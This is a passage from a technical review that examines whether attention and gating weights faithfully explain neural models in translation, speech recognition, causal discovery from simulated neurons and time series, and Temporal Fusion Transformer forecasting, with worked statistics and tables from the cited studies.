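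The attention results in the table come from the best layer in each case, which a researcher can identify only with human alignments. Across all layers, the average error of the raw weights was about 68% for both ways of matching. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried choosing the layer with the largest weighted vectors, which needs no annotations. That layer had an error of 25.0% when matched with the word just written, as low as the best layer's, but 83.0% when matched with the next word.

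The layer that contributes the longest vectors is apparently also the one that aligns well, but it aligns with a word that the decoder already has. Its attention map is therefore poor evidence about which source word led to the next output word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà raise a similar objection and base their analysis on alignments with the next word, even though those alignments have a higher error.

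### Why a match shows only plausibility

GIZA++ has the lowest error in the table, though it has no access to the translation model. A map can therefore agree closely with human alignments without describing anything that happens inside the network. The annotators also had no access to the model. They marked correspondences between two sentences, and those correspondences are the same whichever model translates the sentences.

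A faithful map can also score badly. The German word "sie" can mean "she" or "they", and in "sie kommen" the verb ending shows that it means "they". An annotator would link "they" only to "sie". To translate "sie" correctly, a model has to use the verb or some other clue, but a map that pointed to the verb would be marked wrong.

Attention to the end marker causes the same problem. It can correctly indicate that a word such as "gentlemen" came mostly from the preceding English words, but it counts as a mistake in the error rate. Masking the marker lowers the error rate but discards that information.

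The usual test procedure adds to the difference between alignment and explanation. Researchers feed the decoder the reference translation word by word and score its attention against the next reference word, even if the model would have written something else. In one of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's examples, the source begins "Herr Kommissar", the reference begins "Commissioner" and the model's own translation begins "Mr". Attention to "Herr" would fit the model's choice but count as an error.

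### Attribution maps as guidance for another model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, judged maps by whether they help a second model translate. They extracted the maps from pretrained Opus-MT translation models, used as teachers, in three ways: averaging cross-attention over all heads and layers, value zeroing, and measuring the length of the gradient for each source token. For each source token, they kept only the highest-scoring position in the translation. They then trained new models of the same design from scratch on about 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair. They multiplied the encoder's self-attention scores by the map before the softmax, in both training and testing.

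The table shows the resulting BLEU scores. The map in the last row marked every pair of source and target words that share a part of speech, without using a teacher model.

| Map given to the new model | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradient length | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Cross-attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
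| Value zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Matching parts of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

Cross-attention raises BLEU by between 5.6 and 24.7 points while gradients barely help, but this is weaker support for cross-attention than it first appears. The teacher produced each map from a source sentence together with its reference translation, so even at test time the new model can use the map to find roughly where each source word's counterpart belongs in the correct translation. A map that reveals more of that translation will produce a better score, whether or not it describes how the teacher works.

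The part-of-speech map contains no information about any model's internal workings, yet it helped more than cross-attention in two of the four language pairs. The maps also play a different role in the new model, since they relate source words to target words, while the encoder's self-attention relates source words to one another. The experiment shows that cross-attention contains useful information about how two sentences correspond, which is close to what the alignment studies measured.

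### Comparing attention with saliency in speech models

Attribution scores, unlike human alignments, come from the same model as the attention map. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci et al., 2025) uses them to examine speech recognition and speech translation, where developers already use cross-attention to estimate when each word was spoken and to guide translation while someone is still speaking.

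The study covers three encoder–decoder models. The base model has 125 million parameters, was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech, and transcribes English. The small and large models have 474 million and 878 million parameters, were trained on more than 150,000 hours, and both transcribe and translate English and Italian. Papi and colleagues trained the base model themselves. They chose the other two because their training data are public, which let them avoid testing on recordings the models might have been trained on. The test set contains about three hours of English and six hours of Italian speeches from the European Parliament.

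Each recording enters the model as a *spectrogram*, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech fill 80,000 cells. Before the main encoder layers, the model reduces every four columns to one position, so the decoder attends to 250 positions for those ten seconds, each covering 40 milliseconds.

To find out which cells matter, Papi and colleagues used SPES, a perturbation method designed for models that produce text from speech. SPES groups cells with similar energy patterns, sets each group to zero with a probability of one half, and runs the model again. It keeps the previous output words fixed and measures how much the probabilities for the next token change:

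KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P′(w)]

P(w) is the original probability of token w, and P′(w) is its probability after the masking. The result is zero if nothing changes. If there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.23. SPES repeats this 20,000 times and combines the results into a score for each cell. The measure is never negative, so the score shows the size of an effect but not whether the sound made a word more or less likely.

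The correlation between attention and this input map could be low because the weights misrepresent what the decoder uses, or because the encoder moved information to other positions before the decoder attended to it. To separate these causes, Papi and colleagues made another map by setting the encoder's output vectors to zero at random, each with a probability of 0.7, and running only the decoder. This map and the attention weights refer to the same encoded positions, so context mixing in the encoder cannot make them disagree. If attention agrees better with the encoder-output map than with the input map, the difference is an estimate of how much mixing lowers agreement with the input map.

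The estimate is rough because the two maps differ in other ways. One comes from masking groups of cells, the other from masking single positions at a higher rate. The input map also has a frequency dimension that attention lacks, so Papi and colleagues reduced the map to the highest score in each 40-millisecond window.

Papi and colleagues compared the maps using Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace had used on text classifiers, is sensitive to the arbitrary order of the many positions that hardly matter. Papi and colleagues also rescaled the attention at each time frame to reduce the influence of attention sinks. Their results therefore describe a corrected map, and the raw weights that papers usually plot may agree less well.

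### Single heads and averages

Individual heads were unreliable. In the base model, their correlations with the input map ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, and heads in the first two layers stayed below 0.18. Averaging the heads within each layer gave 0.11 in the first layer and 0.588 in the sixth, the best result for this model. Averaging over all heads and layers gave 0.577.

Averaging attention across heads hides what each head does, but here it brings the attention map closer to the saliency map. A saliency map reflects the whole model's response, and different heads may use different parts of the relevant sound. A published map of one hand-picked head could therefore be much less representative than an average, especially if the head is in an early layer.

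The next table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers. It also gives their squares, rounded to whole percentages, which are not in the paper.

| Model and task | Correlation with input map | Square | Correlation with encoder-output map | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English recognition | 0.577 | 33% | 0.752 | 57% |
| Small, English recognition | 0.633 | 40% | 0.706 | 50% |
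| Large, English recognition | 0.621 | 39% | 0.718 | 52% |
| Small, Italian recognition | 0.539 | 29% | 0.594 | 35% |
| Large, Italian recognition | 0.544 | 30% | 0.573 | 33% |
| Small, English to Italian | 0.549 | 30% | 0.659 | 43% |
| Large, English to Italian | 0.551 | 30% | 0.683 | 47% |
| Small, Italian to English | 0.485 | 24% | 0.519 | 27% |
| Large, Italian to English | 0.492 | 24% | 0.633 | 40% |

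Attention agrees better with the encoder-output map in every row, by 0.03 to 0.18, so context mixing probably explains part of the shortfall. Two of the large model's results may have been swapped. Its 0.633 for Italian to English is well above the best single layer for that task (0.553), while its 0.573 for Italian recognition is below the best single layer for that task (0.619). Swapping them back would not change the overall range.

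Even without the encoder's mixing, the correlations are well short of 1. The weights still leave out the value vectors, the residual path, and an indirect route through the decoder. When the decoder produces the fifth word, its self-attention can use information from the recording that earlier decoder positions have already collected. Zeroing an encoded position removes that information too, but the fifth word's cross-attention weights do not necessarily reflect its effect.

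### What "half" can mean

Papi and colleagues state that cross-attention accounts for 49–63% of input relevance and 52–75% of encoder-output relevance. These percentages are correlation coefficients multiplied by 100. The share of the variation in saliency that a linear prediction from attention can explain, however, is the square of the correlation coefficient, which gives about 24–40% for the input and 27–57% for the encoder output. The true shares may be slightly higher, because the coefficients are averages over many recordings and the average of the squares is at least as large as the square of the average.

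Describing a correlation of 0.5 as "half" is correct in one sense, because a position whose attention is one standard deviation above the mean has a predicted saliency half a standard deviation above the mean saliency. It does not mean that attention weights identify half of the important sounds or explain half of the model's words. For the base model, whose correlation is 0.577, predicting saliency from attention reduces the typical error by only 18% compared with always guessing the mean.

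The correlation also depends on how the researchers compress the input map. On development data, with the same model and attention weights, taking the highest score in each window gave a correlation of 0.572, while taking the average gave 0.459. The researchers had good reason to prefer the highest score, which gave better results in a deletion test. Speech saliency tends to concentrate in narrow frequency bands below 2,000 hertz, and averaging over all 80 bands dilutes it. Still, averaging is a reasonable alternative, and it would have lowered the share of variation explained from 33% to 21%.

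### Correlation with an imperfect reference

Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver reference" because no perfect one exists. How much this matters is easy to calculate. Let r₁ be the correlation between attention and SPES, and r₂ the correlation between SPES and the true effect of each position, supposing someone could measure it. The correlation between attention and the true effect must then lie within

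r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

A moderate correlation between two methods shows that they differ, but not which one is wrong. If r₁ is 0.577 and r₂ is 0.8, the result could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.95, so attention could be almost useless or better than SPES. Even if r₂ were 0.95, the range would be 0.29 to 0.80.

Agreement between attention and saliency maps is also ambiguous, because both may follow something outside the model. A transcript has the same word order as the recording, so any sensible map for speech recognition runs roughly along a diagonal. A diagonal band drawn from when each word was spoken would probably correlate with saliency too, although it would contain no information about the network. Comparing attention with such a band would show how much of the agreement is specific to the model. Correlations are higher for English recognition than for translation from English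 into Italian, where word order can change. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to translation being more complex, but the data also fit an explanation based on word order.

### Deletion scores and computing time

Papi and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the base model. This test doesn't assume that SPES is correct. They removed parts of the spectrogram in order of importance, 5% at a time, and tracked the word error rate. A higher score means that recognition deteriorated faster. Attention scored 41.2, the SPES map reduced to time positions scored 52.9, and the full SPES map scored 91.3.

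Most of the gap in deletion score between attention and the full map comes from resolution. The reduced map scores 38.4 points lower than the full map because it ranks whole moments of sound instead of separate frequencies, and attention scores another 11.7 points lower. Each attention weight covers all 80 frequency bands over 40 milliseconds, so even perfect weights could not show that a word depended on one band. The reduced map's much lower score also weakens the correlations, because Papi and colleagues compared attention with that map but defend SPES by citing its deletion scores above 90.

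Deleting sound in a random order would also damage recognition, so zero is not the natural baseline for these scores, and the ratio of 41.2 to 91.3 should not be read as another "half". The test may favour SPES somewhat, since both the test and SPES set parts of the spectrogram to zero. But the test measures an effect within the model, and the gap of 11.7 points at equal resolution is probably the fairest single comparison in the study.

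Attention's main advantage is speed. On one GPU, transcribing the English test set with the base model and saving the attention weights took about 2.5 minutes. Computing the explanation maps took about 27 hours, roughly 650 times as long. For the large model, attention took 3 to 6.5 minutes and the maps took 6 to 8 days.

Papi and colleagues recommend cross-attention as a supplementary signal that takes little compute, and suggest that developers who estimate word timings from a single head or layer might do better by averaging several. Their correlations don't show whether averaging would improve the timings, because a timing is a claim about alignment. A developer can check it against the moment the speaker said the word, without knowing which part of the sound the model used.

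## Simulated systems whose causal links are known

Causal links are harder to check than word timings because they are rarely known for real data. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations and therefore knows which series drives which. Several groups have trained forecasting models on simulated data and compared the inferred links with the true ones. This work includes the strongest case for interpreting cross-attention as causal, although the result depends on an unusual model design.

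### One route between neurons

Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023), in *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, tried to infer the connections between neurons from their activity. They simulated 160 networks, ten for each combination of network size (5, 10, 20 or 40 neurons) and probability that each possible connection existed (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8). Four-fifths of the neurons were excitatory, meaning they raised the voltage of the neurons they connected to, and the rest were inhibitory, meaning they lowered it. Each simulation ran for 5,000 one-millisecond steps, and every neuron also received its own random input.

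Their forecaster, Causalformer, is an encoder-decoder model that predicts every neuron's voltage one step ahead from a short stretch of past voltages. They trained it on each network ten times with different random seeds. They scored neuron A's influence on neuron B by summing the cross-attention weights from B's future position to all positions in A's history, across all heads, then averaging over test samples and the ten models.

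Lu and colleagues compared these scores with MVGC, a standard toolbox that uses linear equations to test for Granger causality. They measured both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real connection scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of neurons without one. Guessing normally gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cross-attention did about as well as MVGC in networks of 5 and 10 neurons and clearly better in networks of 20 and 40, though the paper only plots these results and doesn't give exact values. Lu and colleagues speculate that larger networks amplify nonlinear behaviour, which linear equations miss.

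The scores for small networks are probably too high for both methods. No neuron in the simulation connects to itself, and the researchers set these self-connections to zero in the inferred matrix too, but apparently still counted them when calculating the scores. Each one is then guaranteed to be correct. In a five-neuron network with a connection probability of 0.8, about 16 of the 20 possible connections between different neurons exist. The four missing connections and the five self-connections make nine absent connections, so random scores for the connections between different neurons would give an AUROC of about 0.78. In a 40-neuron network with the same probability, they would give only 0.56. Counting self-connections raises both methods' scores, so it does not explain attention's advantage in large networks.

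Causalformer's design makes its cross-attention weights interpretable. In the encoder, each neuron attends only to its own history, so an encoded position for neuron A contains no information about other neurons. The decoder starts from empty placeholders for the future values, and these placeholders never attend to one another. A's past can therefore affect neuron B's forecast only through cross-attention from B's future position to A's history. If the encoder mixed the histories, information about A could reach B through a position labelled C. Lu and colleagues stress that both the encoder and the decoder must keep the neurons separate.

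This separation is not enough to support a full causal reading of the weights. If B's position gave A's history a weight of zero, A could not affect the forecast for B. But a large weight doesn't guarantee an effect, which also depends on the value vector. And because a softmax never gives exactly zero, identifying connections requires a threshold. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a neuroscientist with real recordings would have to choose one.

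The weights also don't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory connections, and the comparison doesn't test for this because the true matrix contains a 1 for either kind. Attention maps usually differed between training seeds, so Lu and colleagues averaged ten models. A single map could be much less accurate. The study also compared Causalformer only with a linear method, so part of its advantage may come from better forecasting rather than from the attention weights. Deleting each neuron's history from the trained model and measuring the change in its forecasts would have helped to separate these two explanations.

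A multimodal forecaster could use the same design. It would have to encode the text and the numbers separately and let each forecast position attend to both within one softmax, with no other route from the text to the forecast.

*NetFormer* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the missing signs by removing the softmax. Its weights are products of queries and keys, so they can be negative and need not sum to 1. The values are the neurons' current activity, and the model predicts a neuron's next activity by adding the weighted sum of these values to its current activity. This makes the weights much easier to interpret. A weight of −0.2 on a neuron with an activity of 3 lowers the prediction by 0.6.

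The researchers tested NetFormer on a simulated neuron with 100 inputs whose connection strengths changed over time. NetFormer could not recover individual strengths at each moment, but after smoothing, the median correlation between the inferred and true trends was 0.61. Removing the softmax, as NetFormer does, may make training less stable. *POCO* (2025) extended NetFormer to forecasts several steps ahead and put a softmax back because training over long horizons was unstable.

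### How stacked layers hide a link

In *Transforming Causality*, Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025) give a simple example of what goes wrong without separate routes. Suppose a designer masks attention so that series 1 cannot directly influence series 3, but series 1 can influence series 2, and series 2 can influence series 3. In the first layer, position 2 takes in information from series 1. In the second, position 3 receives that information by attending to position 2. Series 1 therefore affects the forecast for series 3, even though the weight from position 3 to position 1 is zero in both layers.

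Huang and colleagues prevent this by using separate positions for the inputs and the forecasts, much as Causalformer does. But they find the links by shifting each input slightly up and down and measuring the change in the forecast, rather than by reading them from attention. On three collections of simulated data, this gave F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.84 with a four-layer model, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for *CausalFormer* (2024). That model is unrelated to Lu and colleagues' similarly named Causalformer and derives its links from a form of relevance propagation.

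Attention did much worse in Neuroformer, a model that puts the spikes of all neurons into one sequence and processes them with stacked self-attention layers. In *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*, Kodama and Loparo (2025) tested it on about a million spikes from 300 simulated neurons, three of which were hubs with unusually strong outgoing connections. They combined the attention between each pair of neurons across layers and found that its squared correlation with the true connections was 0.110, compared with 0.262 for a generalized linear model, a much simpler statistical method.

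Neuroformer's lack of signs does not explain this result, because agreement fell further, to 0.040, when Kodama and Loparo compared only the sizes of the connections. The figures are slightly doubtful because one of the paper's squared correlations is negative, which is impossible. They may all be ordinary correlations, in which case the agreement was even weaker.

Attention was better at showing which neurons receive similar inputs. The squared rank correlation was 0.670, just above the simpler model's 0.636. But two neurons that share an input don't necessarily influence each other. In a network with three dominant hubs, a map that captured little more than the hubs' connections might also score well on this measure.

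### A theorem about gradients

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* turns from attention weights to gradients, and proves when a forecaster's gradients reveal the causes in the system that produced the data. Let a be a past value of series A and b the next value of series B. Under four assumptions, together with some technical conditions on smoothness, a is a direct cause of b exactly when

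H = E[(∂ log p(b | past) / ∂a)²] > 0

Here p is the true probability distribution of b given all the recorded past values, and E is an average over the data. H measures how strongly p responds when a changes slightly and every other past value stays the same.

Suppose b equals 3a plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 4. When the noise variance is constant, H is the average squared gradient of the best forecast divided by that variance, so here H is 9/4 = 2.25. A third series, C, has an H of zero if it does not appear in the equation for b, even if it is closely correlated with both A and B.

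The four assumptions are:

- Once the direct causes of b are fixed, hidden processes create no further dependence between b and the other past values.
- Every cause takes at least one time step to act.
- The input window goes back far enough to include every direct cause.
- Effects never cancel exactly (the faithfulness assumption of causal discovery).

The proof relies on the fact that if the gradient with respect to a is zero everywhere, a adds no information about b beyond what the other past values provide. The first assumption implies that a past value adds such information only if it is a direct cause, and the fourth implies that every direct cause does.

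The theorem applies to any model that fits the distribution well enough, as the paper points out, so it does not require a transformer or attention. In the paper's experiments, a convolutional network performed about as well as the transformer in many settings. On two of three more realistic datasets, covering air quality and medicine, a plain two-layer network recovered the links better than a simplified transformer. The paper's title therefore implies a larger role for the architecture than the theorem supports.

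The theorem also assumes a perfect fit, which a model trained on limited data does not achieve. On ten series with linear relations, the transformer reached an F1 score of 0.95. On one group of nonlinear systems, where each effect rose or fell steadily with its cause, it averaged 0.40.

The paper also compares attention weights with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which it uses in place of the gradients, as ways to recover the links from the trained transformer. In one-layer models, attention weights recovered the links fairly well and agreed with the relevance scores. In four-layer models, attention weights provided little information about the links. Relevance scores worked at both depths, and for nonlinear systems and long delays they were more accurate in the deeper models. The paper presents these results in a chart without exact values.

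This decoder-only transformer places all the past values in one sequence and uses self-attention, so the experiment does not test cross-attention directly. But the likely explanation applies to cross-attention too. In a one-layer model, attention acts on positions that each still contain a single past value, which is close to the condition Causalformer enforces with its masks. In a deeper model, later layers attend to positions that mix several values. If this mixing is the cause, the attention weights in a deep model that kept its series separate could still show the causal links, while those in a single cross-attention layer after a mixing encoder would not.

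### Attention as a source of candidates

Other methods use attention while training a forecaster but test the resulting links in another way. Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, use it to select the ten most attended of the last 20 time steps, then apply attention between the series. After training, they mask one series at a time and calculate

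ln(error variance with A masked / error variance with A present)

If masking A raises the variance of B's forecast errors from 1 to 1.5, the score for the link from A to B is 0.41. The final score is therefore an effect within the model, not an attention weight.

On 80 simulated datasets with linear relations and between four and ten series, the average AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for conventional Granger analysis. But the conventional method was at a severe disadvantage because each dataset had only 150 time steps and the analysis used a window of 20. With ten series, each regression equation has 200 coefficients but only 130 time steps to estimate them from, so an ordinary regression has no unique solution.

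The masking score also differs from a standard Granger test, which fits a new model without A. If series C contains the same information as A, the new model can forecast just as well using C. The model trained by Mahesh and colleagues cannot switch to C, so if it has learned to use A, masking A will increase its errors even though A adds no information beyond what C contains.

In *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each token represent a stretch of one series instead of all the series at one moment, so attention weights relate series to series. They replace the softmax with sparsemax, which can give weights of exactly zero. They treat the series with the largest accumulated weights as possible causes, then shuffle each candidate's values over time and keep it only if the forecast gets considerably worse.

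| Data | F1 of Liu and colleagues' method | Best F1 among six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hénon maps (linked chaotic series) | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| Simulated finance | 0.586 | 0.556 |
| Lorenz-96 (simplified atmosphere) | 0.769 | 0.714 |
| Simulated brain scans | 0.837 | 0.792 |

Going back to a softmax lowered precision on these datasets, so exact zeros seem to help. But Liu and colleagues report results only for attention combined with the shuffling step, so it is unclear how accurate the attention weights would be alone.

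Some papers still make stronger claims for attention. *CausalMoE* (2026) presents a multimodal model for finding Granger causes and states that its attention across variables "enables direct causal interpretation". However, the paper defines a link by a non-zero entry in a matrix of learned parameters that training can reduce to exactly zero, rather than by a large attention weight.

### A hidden common cause

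In the networks that Lu and colleagues simulated, the forecaster had access to every neuron. A real recording covers only a fraction of the neurons in a brain. Suppose an unrecorded neuron H drives neuron A after one millisecond and neuron B after two, while A and B have no connection:

Aₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + noise

Bₜ = Hₜ₋₂ + noise

Let H and the two noise terms be independent of each other and across time steps, each with variance 1. Aₜ₋₁ contains Hₜ₋₂, the same signal that reaches B at time t. The best linear forecast of Bₜ from the recorded neurons is therefore 0.5 × Aₜ₋₁. Using A reduces the forecast's error variance from 2 to 1.5, so A Granger-causes B in these recordings.

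| | H not recorded | H recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance without A | 2 | 1 |
| Error variance with A | 1.5 | 1 |
| Change in the forecast of B if A's value in the input rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in B if an experimenter raises A's activity by 1 | 0 | 0 |

When H is missing, A helps the model forecast, and deleting A from the input makes the forecast worse. An attention map with a large weight on A could therefore be entirely faithful to the model. But A has no causal influence on B outside the model, so stimulating A with an electrode would not change B.

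A more faithful explanation method would not correct this mistake, because attention, relevance scores and deletion all describe the forecaster, which does depend on A. Recording H would solve the problem, because the best forecast would then use H and ignore A. Lu and colleagues similarly warn that predictability does not always imply causality, especially when some relevant variables are unobserved.

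The first assumption of the theorem about gradients excludes this case. The same paper calls interventions the gold standard for causal relationships, and reports that its relevance scores agree closely with the effect of shifting each input by one standard deviation. But this experiment changes the forecaster's inputs, not the system that generated them. Applied to the neurons above, it would shift A's value by 1.41 and change the forecast for B by 0.71, although B itself would not respond.

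*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* also tests simulated systems with hidden variables. The table includes DYNOTEARS, an established method for finding causal links in time series. The last column follows from other numbers in the paper but does not appear there.

| Hidden variables | Transformer's precision | Transformer's recall | Transformer's F1 | DYNOTEARS's F1 | True links between recorded series |
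|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | about 23 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.93 | about 13 |

The paper concludes that transformers tend to learn false links as the number of hidden variables grows, which is plausible, but these scores do not show it. The procedure selects the three strongest candidates for each series, and the figures imply that it always selected 30 links. With only 13 true links left to find, even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of about 0.44. A recall of 1.00 means the selected candidates included every true link, so the transformer did as well as the rule allowed. DYNOTEARS does not have to select a fixed number of links, and its score hardly changed.

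Several remedies for hidden causes add a component that the forecaster lacks. In one experiment in the same paper, passing the transformer's links to L-PCMCI, a method designed to allow for hidden common causes, improved accuracy considerably. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) presents a graph network with extra nodes representing unrecorded neurons. The network handled false correlations better than standard methods did on simulated circuits and recordings from mice.

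Huang and colleagues rely on human knowledge instead. In their example, ice-cream sales correlate with drownings, and a user who knows that one doesn't cause the other can forbid the link and retrain the model. This works because the answer is obvious, but researchers recording two neurons are usually trying to find out whether one drives the other.

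## Attention and gating weights as explanations of forecasts

Forecasts of electricity demand or shop sales rarely come with a known causal graph, so developers have mostly judged their models' attention and gating weights by whether they look sensible. The usual example is the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), probably the forecaster most often called interpretable. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model, which produces one set of weights over input variables and another over time steps.

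### How the Temporal Fusion Transformer works

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to forecast 30 days of sales from the previous 90. TFT separates facts that never change, such as the store number, from records of the past, such as earlier sales, and from future values known in advance, such as holidays. It turns each variable on each day into a vector. For each of these three types of input, a small network takes all the vectors together and produces one score per variable, and a softmax turns the scores into *variable-selection weights*. The model then forms a weighted average:

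xₜ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ zₜⱼ

Here zₜⱼ is the processed vector of variable j on day t, and wₜⱼ is its selection weight. The calculation resembles attention, with variables in place of positions.

A recurrent encoder reads the averages for the past days in order, and a recurrent decoder continues through the future days. The model joins the two sequences and applies one attention layer to the result.

This layer is self-attention, not textbook cross-attention, because its queries, keys and values all come from the joined sequence. A mask hides later days, so the forecast for the tenth future day can draw on the whole past and on the future days up to the tenth. The weights on the past can therefore add up to less than 1.

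Each head has its own queries and keys, but all the heads share one set of values, and the model averages their outputs. If two heads give a day weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that day's value enters the average with a weight of 0.5. The averaged map therefore contains the exact coefficients the layer uses, which is not true of ordinary heads.

Sharing values solves only the averaging problem. The value vectors can still differ in length, and the recurrent encoder has already mixed information from earlier days into each position. Gated connections also let information bypass the attention layer, so last week's sales can reach the forecast through the recurrent layers alone.

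### What its developers read from the weights

Lim and colleagues averaged the attention weights over test data from four fields. For hourly electricity use and road traffic, the weights had clear spikes at daily intervals. For retail sales, the weights had a weaker weekly pattern and were highest on the last few days. For stock index volatility, the weights were even on average. Lim and colleagues say such patterns show the past time steps on which the model bases its decisions.

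They also measured how far the attention weights for the S&P 500 index departed from their average at each moment between 2001 and 2015. The departures peaked in volatile periods such as the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest using these departures to detect regime changes.

They ranked the variables by their selection weights. Among the past inputs for electricity, the hour of the day had a median weight of 0.462 and past consumption had 0.359. In the retail data, past sales had 0.324 and the day of the week had only 0.007. Retail sales follow a weekly pattern, but the model may hardly need the day-of-week label because past sales already contain that pattern and the attention layer can look up sales from seven days earlier.

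As their main check, Lim and colleagues ran an ablation study, retraining the model with one component removed or replaced at a time. In one version, they replaced the attention weights with a learned matrix that was the same for every input. This change and the removal of the recurrent layers each raised the error of the 90th-percentile forecast by more than 6% on average. Using fixed coefficients for variable selection raised it by about 4%.

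Weights that adapt to the input therefore improve the forecasts. But a fixed matrix can contain daily spikes too, so the ablation doesn't test whether the spikes mark the hours that matter to the forecast. The electricity data offer some indirect evidence that they do. On those data, the model's median forecast improved without the recurrent layers, and Lim and colleagues suggest that direct attention to previous days helps the model learn the daily cycle. They did not delete the hours or variables with large weights to see whether the forecast changed.

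Later papers have continued to rank variables this way. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) treats the selection weights as relative importance and ranks rainfall from the Daymet dataset above rainfall from two others, Maurer and NLDAS. All three datasets estimate rainfall, so a model could rely on any of them, and the ranking may have little to do with rivers. *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) states that the weights measure the influence of inputs on the prediction. In its examples, the only future input has a weight of 1.0, but a softmax always gives a single input that weight, regardless of its influence.

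### Selection weights and known effects

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) compares TFT's selection weights with known effects. The paper is mainly about SHAPformer, an encoder–decoder transformer that forecasts a week of hourly electricity load from the week before and can calculate Shapley values for its own forecasts.

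Computing Shapley values requires a model's outputs with some inputs missing. SHAPformer divides its inputs into groups and leaves out a group by masking the attention to it. The load on each of the seven past days is one group, and so is each other variable, such as the month. The model masks missing variables in an attention step within each hour, and missing days in the encoder's self-attention and the decoder's cross-attention. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being masked, so the model learns to forecast from any combination of groups.

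To explain a forecast, SHAPformer runs on every possible combination of the 14 input groups, 16,384 (2¹⁴) in total. It then applies a variant of the Shapley formula that treats the past load as one player and then divides its credit among the seven days. One explanation took about 22 seconds on the synthetic data, compared with 19 minutes for a standard method that replaces missing inputs with sampled values. SHAPformer uses attention only to include or exclude groups. It calculates the explanation from the resulting changes in the forecast, not from the size of the attention weights.

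For the test, Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 two-week examples of hourly load. The load followed a daily curve that was flatter at weekends. Each day had a 10% chance of being a holiday, which followed Sunday's curve. The month shifted the load slightly, and a multiplier scaled it up or down. The models also received two inputs of pure noise. Because the researchers knew how the data were generated, they could calculate Shapley values for the generating procedure itself and use them as the true importances.

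SHAPformer's importances came close to these, except that it underestimated the month. TFT produced separate weights for past and future inputs. Neither set, nor any linear combination of the two, resembled the true importances. TFT also gave some weight to both noise inputs. Yet it forecast as well as SHAPformer, with a root mean squared error of 0.059 compared with 0.060. The load contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so both models were probably near the best achievable error.

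Some weight on the noise is unavoidable, because a softmax can't give exactly zero. The weight needn't mean that the noise affected the forecast, and the low error suggests that it hardly did. If so, the weight is a poor measure of importance, although Hertel and colleagues and many others have read it as one.

The mismatch on the other inputs is harder to interpret, because the true importances describe the data, not TFT. A model can infer the hour and weekday from the past load, so two accurate models can rely on different inputs, as Hertel and colleagues acknowledge. When they explained an ordinary transformer with two other Shapley methods, the results also differed from the true importances, and one method assigned importance to the noise inputs. SHAPformer also has an advantage because its training on random subsets of the inputs resembles the averaging over missing inputs that defines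 the true importances.

This test covers TFT's variable selection weights, so it doesn't show whether the model's attention finds the right time steps. Part of the lesson still applies to attention, because both kinds of weight multiply vectors without reflecting their length or later use. The selection weights are easier to interpret, since each applies to a single variable before the recurrent layers mix anything.

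### Deleting what the weights highlight

In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of weight together by multiplying TFT's attention weight for each time step by its selection weight for each variable. This gives a map with one score per input cell. They then masked the highest-scoring cells, roughly 14% to 20% of the input, and measured how far the forecast moved. In a second run, they kept only those cells. The table gives both shifts as a share of the shift when every cell is masked. A good map should have a large value in the first column and a small one in the second, and its overall score is the first value minus the second.

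| Dataset | Top cells deleted | Only top cells kept | TFT's score | Score of a linear model's exact attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electrical equipment, hourly) | 0.798 | 2.276 | −1.478 | 0.387 |
| ETTm1 (electrical equipment, every 15 minutes) | 0.565 | 0.912 | −0.347 | 0.521 |
| Weather | 0.646 | 0.226 | 0.420 | 0.838 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that TFT's top inputs often fail to reproduce its own forecast. That is correct for the first two datasets, but the first column is more favourable to those inputs. Deleting about a seventh of the cells in ETTh1 moved the forecast 80% as far as masking everything, so those cells apparently mattered. Keeping only those cells moved the forecast more than twice as far as masking everything, but this may be because the model was never trained on such windows.

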